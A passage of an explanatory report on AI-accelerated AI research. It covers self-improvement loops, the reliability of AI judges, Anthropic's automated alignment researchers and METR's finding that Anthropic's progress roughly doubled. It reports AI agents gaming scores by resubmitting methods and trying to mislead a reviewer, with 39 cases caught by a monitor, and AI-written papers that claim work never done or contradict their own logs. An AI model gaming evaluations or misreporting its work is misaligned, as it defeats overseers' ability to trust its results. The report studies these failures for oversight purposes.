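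Keeping problems at the edge of the solver's ability can conflict with keeping them varied. When Li and colleagues compared each question with sixteen others instead of eight, the questions became more varied but the solver learned less. They suspect that the stricter check also rejected harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver still needed.

Adding new data from outside seems to be the most direct way to extend a loop. *RemoteZero* (2026) describes a model that learned to find places in satellite images without human labels. Over six rounds with a fixed set of images, its accuracy on one test rose from 63.2% to 71.3%, but the last round added only half a point. When the set of images kept growing, the model continued to make substantial gains.

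Most of these results concern loops that keep their gains, which is a weaker achievement than accelerating. R-Quest's best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, and five more rounds added only 0.28 points. These loops keep model size fixed, and *Absolute Zero* gained more with larger models, so a company that also enlarged its models might see the gains last longer.

*MM-Zero* (2026) comes closest to an exception. Its loop trained models to reason about images, and their average score in visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds and to 56.6% in two more. The average gain per round grew slightly, from about 1.1 points to 1.25, but R-Zero also seemed to be working well in its third round, just before it began to decline.

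## Can automated systems judge one another's analyses?

Programs can run code and check proofs, but a person or another AI model has to judge whether a research idea deserves a month of work. AI systems now produce analyses much faster than people can read them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from Arcadia Impact, describes three automated AI safety projects that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of dense jargon. The researchers who looked through them often came away with the wrong impression.

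When analyses become quick to produce but remain slow to judge, judging limits how fast the loop runs, as waiting for training runs did in the 100-day project. An AI judge would remove this delay, but whether the loop still gained anything would depend on how often the judge was right and how many of the analyses were good.

### What a 90% accurate judge lets through

Suppose AI systems produce 10,000 findings a week about how to improve the next model, and 5% of them, or 500, are right. An AI judge checks them all, with 90% accuracy on both right and wrong findings. It accepts 450 of the right findings and 950 of the wrong ones, so only 32% of what it accepts is right.

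The judge is still useful. If a person takes an hour to check a finding, people would spend 20 hours for every right finding without the judge and about three with it. But the time with the judge rises if output grows faster than the supply of good ideas. Suppose the systems now produce 100,000 findings a week, of which 1,000 are right. The same judge accepts 900 right findings and 9,900 wrong ones, so people spend 12 hours for each right one.

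If nobody checks, all 1,400 accepted findings from the first batch go into the next system. If each right finding improves that system by one unit, the system gets worse overall when the average wrong finding does about half a unit of damage. Even harmless mistakes use chips and time, which lowers what Burtsev calls the surviving fraction, the part of a gain that reaches the next system.

Errors can also spread to later work. Suppose every new finding relies on two from the round before, and is right only if both of them are. If 95% of the first round's findings are right, the share falls to 90%, 81%, 66% and 44% over the next four rounds, even with no new mistakes. This calculation assumes that the errors are scattered at random and that nobody notices them. In practice, someone often discovers that a result is wrong when they try to use it, so a loop that keeps testing its results on real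 models can remove old errors. A loop in which each written analysis only feeds into the next has much less protection against them.

A second judge helps much more if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If they are, and the two judges are equally accurate, the second passes 405 right findings and 95 wrong ones, which raises the share that is right from 32% to 81%. A single judge with 99% accuracy would do only slightly better, at 84%. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If any similar model would accept half of the 950 wrong findings that passed the first judge, more than 500 also pass the second, and wrong findings still outnumber right ones.

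Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect shared errors of this kind in automated safety research. Research agents have the same parameters and training data, and their studies often rest on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that someone who treats the agents' results as independent confirmations could conclude that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent tries to deceive anyone and no single piece of evidence is wrong.

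There is some evidence that models are poor at finding their own kind of mistake. The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues cites a well-known result that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. It also describes a study in which nine models revised literary translations. The revisions improved fluency and style but were less reliable at making the translations more faithful to the original, and tended to move the text towards the reviser's own way of writing.

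### Safety research with a score and without one

In August 2026 Anthropic published two tests of AI in safety research, with very different results. One used benchmarks to judge which work was good, while the other relied on the AI models' own judgment.

For the first test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and sent the result to a separate program, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's methods and scores, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

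A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. It was zero unless the method improved every benchmark. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its goal is measured. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains did not carry over in this way when agents optimised only one benchmark.

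For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

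The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how good the method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top one would typically look about 13 points better than it was. The paper therefore treats the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

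AI systems also did some of the judging. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each method's code before training and could reject it, and a monitor looked for cheating after each run. The monitor found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and one such method reached the top three for the failure it targeted. Eight agents tried to mislead the reviewer, but none of their methods reached the top three. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents were not trying hard to hide it.

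Another trial came closer to a real improvement loop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in automated safety audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72%. The audits covered only the same ten failures, so the trial does not show that 60 hours of an agent's work could replace the rest of that training.

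The other test, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The answers can't be scored automatically, because much of this research concerns the risks of systems that don't exist yet, so the standard was the opinion of ten safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers scored each one, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

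The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on average, and Fable 5's lead over that is uncertain. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Fable 5 was at the edge of that range, and all the other models were inside it.

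The human judgements used as the standard were not very reliable either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time. Keeping only the strongly confident judgements made after discussion raised this to 68%, and requiring a wide gap in scores raised it further. The 77% figure therefore applies to fairly clear cases. About a fifth of the disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, which more reading could not have resolved. In those cases, a model that disagreed with the label could still turn out to be right.

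Some of the models' mistakes may be easy to fix. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though the rubric told them to look at other things. When the researchers removed the question, the models did 17 points better on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the human judges had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models could not search the web, so neither could give a considered opinion.

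AI systems may also produce analyses that appeal to an AI judge whether or not they are right. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sees signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems, often fails to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's opinion. If he is right, judging is harder for AI systems than the worked example suggests, because the wrong findings they see would be the ones most likely to convince a judge rather than a random sample.

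### Better at designing studies than at choosing them

Other tests have also found research judgement improving quickly. Clark and Favaro's *When AI builds itself* compares the next step that Claude proposed in real research sessions with the step that the human researcher took. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Claude Opus 4.7's step was better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. A score of 50% here means that the model is as good as the researcher, whereas on TASTE it means that the model is guessing. Choosing the next step in work already under way is also a smaller decision than choosing what to work on.

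*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured a larger part of the process. Sherburn defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and his benchmark tests the last two. A model gets one of eight open-ended problems in AI research and designs experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on a high-end chip or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts did the same, and the best expert attempt on each problem served as the standard.

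The result is a compute multiplier. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computing power has a multiplier of two. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, 2.3, and its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 probably beat the experts, but by an uncertain amount.

Choosing experiments better has the same effect as adding computing power, so it matters to the dispute about scarce chips. If experiments are half of the research input, as in Forethought's simulations, getting 2.3 times as much from a fixed stock of chips would raise research effort by a factor of about 1.5.

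The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. Both trends can be real, because progress on a research problem usually slows as the easy gains run out, so a slightly better score may be equivalent to a great deal of extra computing. AI's experimental judgement therefore seems to be accelerating by the first measure but not by the second, and eight problems are too few to settle which one better predicts progress in a laboratory.

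AI models seem to be improving faster at designing studies than at choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in more than 90,000 research proposals. The study gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches. The measure rewards predicting what researchers will publish, so an excellent idea that nobody published in 2026 would score badly.

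One likely reason for the difference is how soon a decision can be judged. An experiment in *TasteVal* produces a score within hours, and a developer can train a model on thousands of such scores. The value of a research question may take years to become clear, and TASTE shows how little experts agree in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues list a "lack of taste" among the reasons AI agents might help with only some parts of research, leaving human labour as the bottleneck. Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that this reason has weakened for running experiments but still holds for setting the agenda. A loop can continue for some time with people choosing the problems, as long as each problem keeps many agents busy.

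### An AI judge for papers in other sciences

In a Carnegie Mellon University experiment reported by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each wrote a paper on each of 15 open problems in fields outside AI, such as plasma physics and materials science. Specialists from American national laboratories set the problems. GPT-6 Astra checked each of the 135 papers four times. About 114 failed its checks for scientific integrity, mostly because they described work the systems had not done or gave figures that contradicted the systems' own logs. In 21 cases a system had narrowed the problem without saying so.

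Human scientists always agreed with the judge about the direction of the research, but they agreed about its scientific quality only around two thirds of the time. Comparing a paper with a log is a much more definite task than deciding whether the science is good, so an AI judge may be most useful for catching false claims, which appeared in more than four fifths of the papers in this batch. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants. Eleven of its own 15 papers passed, compared with six for the next best system and four for the one after that. It may have written the most honest papers, or it may have been more easily convinced by work like its own. A judge from another company would help to tell which.

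## Is AI development already speeding itself up?

Small training loops and tests of AI judges show how parts of an improvement loop behave, but the best evidence about a whole company comes from Anthropic. After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its own use of AI was probably the main cause.

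### What METR measured

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to the extracts Mowshowitz published, the company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, figures for spending on AI agents, and the results of internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the METR staff neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

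The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used to calculate their 15% threshold. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR also weighed evidence it could not publish. Overall, it estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that well-specified tasks are those a program or a language model can grade. METR is less sure what has happened on messier tasks.

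Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Someone who followed only public releases would have seen a smaller change, and seen it later.

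METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that almost every version gave a figure of about two. The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. Catching up would weaken the case for a loop, because a company can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already found.

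### What else could have caused the change

Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it did so before October 2025 too. Steady growth in training compute makes the index rise steadily, so compute could explain a steeper rise only if its growth had sped up. METR had the figures and was confident that this had not happened.

If training compute and algorithmic efficiency had each been tripling every year, and each tripling added seven points to the index, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the index would have risen by 14 points a year. To double that rate while algorithms kept improving at the same pace, compute would have had to grow 27-fold a year instead of threefold, a change that would have been hard to miss.

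METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. A hiring spree, a new supply of data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez reports that none of them explains why it has lasted. Breakthroughs have changed the pace before. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

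One reason to think AI is the main cause is that the scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.18.

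Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and the company's forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

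METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its staff disagree about it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

Ord has offered the strongest objection so far. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.4. On an index that used to rise 10 points a year, this would mean that 5 of the latest 19 points came from the jump, leaving 14. METR's compute figures don't fully rule out this explanation, because a company whose total compute grows steadily can still put an unusually large share of it into one run.

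Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the same possibility about an early version of Mythos, and added that Anthropic might optimise its models for the benchmarks it uses internally. If the jump alone explained the estimate, later models should have returned to the old pace and lowered it. Adding them raised it from 1.7 to 1.9, but the confidence interval is much wider than that difference, so this is only mild evidence against Ord's reading. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish, and that METR relied more on the rest.

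### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff describe a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was twice the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR calls these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May 2026 METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. In another survey that month, METR found that people reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

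The meaning of such a multiple is also somewhat unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding definition of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would have to be as happy with its AI as it would be with no AI and staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings as well as coding. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level in the spring.

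Counts of code are less subjective, but they measure output rather than productivity. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, which Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, finds that if the new code is as good as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone make the average researcher more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree.

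Even a real twelvefold gain would be consistent with METR's estimate. Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally and that λ is 0.6, as in the worked examples. Twelve times as much thinking on the same chips raises research effort about 3.5-fold, which raises the flow of new ideas about 2.1-fold. Most of the gain is lost because the number of chips stays the same and researchers duplicate one another's work. A doubled pace is therefore no reason to dismiss the staff's answers, but those answers are also little evidence for it.

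### Discoveries and task length

Faster progress in AI research should eventually show up outside one company's index. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for it in public records of security flaws, mathematics and algorithms.

Security changed most. Researchers reported 9 flaws in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, in all of 2025, and 36 in less than half of 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. Many of the newly reported flaws are minor. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose by 45% while the number that attackers use rose by 10%, though attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw.

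METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it was hard to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to a major preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. On lists of famous open problems, METR counted three that AI had helped to solve in 2026. The list of Millennium Prize problems showed no AI solutions at the time, but it has changed since.

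Progress in algorithms, which matters most for an improvement loop, did not clearly accelerate. METR tracked seven records, including the time to train a small language model, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the speed of Gurobi, which checked the planning problems. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change. AI contributed to two of the records, those for training a small language model and an image classifier, but neither clearly began to improve faster.

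One possible explanation is that AI laboratories are finding better algorithms and keeping them secret, which METR's later findings at Anthropic make more plausible. Companies may also be spending far more on using AI to find security flaws than to improve chess programs, or AI may be better suited to finding flaws. The Gurobi record ends in 2025, too early to show the effect of the newest models. If spending is the reason, algorithms could accelerate next as spending on them rises, but if AI is poorly suited to improving them, the loop would remain weak at a step it depends on.

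METR's task-length measure, by contrast, suggests faster progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task models complete half the time is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. This doubling is almost twice as fast as the old rate of once every seven months, but only about 1.2 times as fast as the 131-day rate Tadepalli used for the period since 2023, so the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the baseline.

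The measure also has limits. In January METR warned that its estimates had usually been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the newest models because the test was running out of hard tasks. METR has since added harder ones. Task lengths were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and operating a computer. Because Kinniment and colleagues test public models, their figure excludes any gains Anthropic made from its unreleased ones.

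### Two readings of the same report

Mowshowitz takes METR's report as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. Rodriguez describes a continuing acceleration in which two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong and regards the report as strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

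METR's search for bottlenecks adds to their concern. It found no significant limit on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of these limits changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in the result. The finding also describes a company whose supply of chips is growing, so it can't show what would happen to the loop if the number of chips were fixed.

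Doubters can point to Ord's estimate, the smaller speed-up relative to other companies and the narrow range of work that the index covers. People also still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. But Tadepalli, who expected to undermine the result, was convinced after testing it against public data.

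Anthropic's position has moved towards METR's. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and in August the company said publicly that the acceleration was below a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

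On 10 November Anthropic told American regulators, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It relied on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and did not claim to have observed the doubling in current ones. It did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner thinks there is a good reason to act on forecasts, because a benchmark improves only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't judge the decision without seeing the forecasts.

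### Why a doubled pace does not settle the loop gain

The doubling of progress is consistent with both readings. It shows only that AI speeds up research, and even a loop gain well below one could produce it, as long as staff and computing power keep growing.

Suppose that this outside growth alone would bring one unit of progress a year, and that the loop gain is 0.5. The first unit makes AI better at research, which brings another half unit. That half brings a quarter, the quarter brings an eighth, and the total approaches two. In general,

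pace with AI's help = pace without it / (1 − loop gain),

provided that the gain is below one and the loop has had time to settle. A gain of 0.5 doubles the pace and then holds it there. The gain of 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from spring data would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to gains between 0.23 and 0.67.

METR's finding on compute fits this account well. It rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a loop with a gain of 0.5 needs only the steady growth that Anthropic already had.

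However, the formula assumes that the pace has stopped rising, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. A loop with a gain above one would also pass through a pace of 1.9 as it sped up, so the measurement can't distinguish a loop that has nearly settled from one in the early stages of accelerating.

### What the next measurements could show

The two cases diverge quickly if nothing else changes. The table starts from a pace of 1.9 and follows the Jones equation with β = 0.5. It assumes that staff and chips keep growing steadily, fast enough to triple efficiency every year without AI's help, and that improvements feed back through the loop without delay.

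| Loop gain from now on | Pace after six months | Pace after one year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI's help was a one-time boost) | 1.6 | 1.4 | Falls back to 1 |
| 0.56 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Levels off near 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 | Levels off at 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.3 | Keeps rising |
| 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.6 | Infinite after about 2.3 years |

People who predict self-sustaining acceleration should therefore expect METR's next estimates to climb well above two within a year, and to keep climbing even if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff. Those who emphasise rising difficulty and scarce inputs should expect the pace to settle near its present level, or to drop if agents have already made the improvements they can or if the supply of chips grows more slowly.

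The view that acceleration will be real but limited is harder to test, because it allows the pace to rise for a while. It predicts fast gains on tasks that a program can grade and slower gains on open-ended research. It also predicts that cycle time will limit the acceleration. In Burtsev's model with half-year rounds and a gain of 1.2, feedback can raise the pace at most 1.44-fold a year, from 1.9 to about 2.7. The table gives 2.6 for a gain of 0.8, so a single reading of 2.6 or 2.7 could come from a loop on either side of the threshold.

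Uncertainty in the index makes the comparison even harder. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, another year of scores might reveal a gain of 1.2 without delay, but would have little chance of distinguishing a gain of 0.56 from one of 0.8. Laboratories would have to publish several other figures along with the pace.

Developers would need to report scores for every model on a fixed set of tests, including models they never release, with the date when most staff could first use each one. Brinsa notes that METR found this date especially useful, because a model can start to help build its successor long before the public hears of it. The dates would also show how long each round of the loop takes and whether the rounds are getting shorter. Yearly figures for research staff, training compute and experiment compute would let outsiders subtract the growth that comes from outside the loop.

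The most useful measurement would be how much research each new model adds. A laboratory could give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the other teams and compare what the two groups achieve on the same chips. If the early teams' advantage grows from one model to the next by more than the difficulty of research does, the loop gain is above one.

Anthropic has most of these figures already. It could also publish its forecasts once they no longer helped competitors, so that others could compare them with what happened. McCandlish promised in November that the company would soon release its own analysis of how fast its progress is accelerating.
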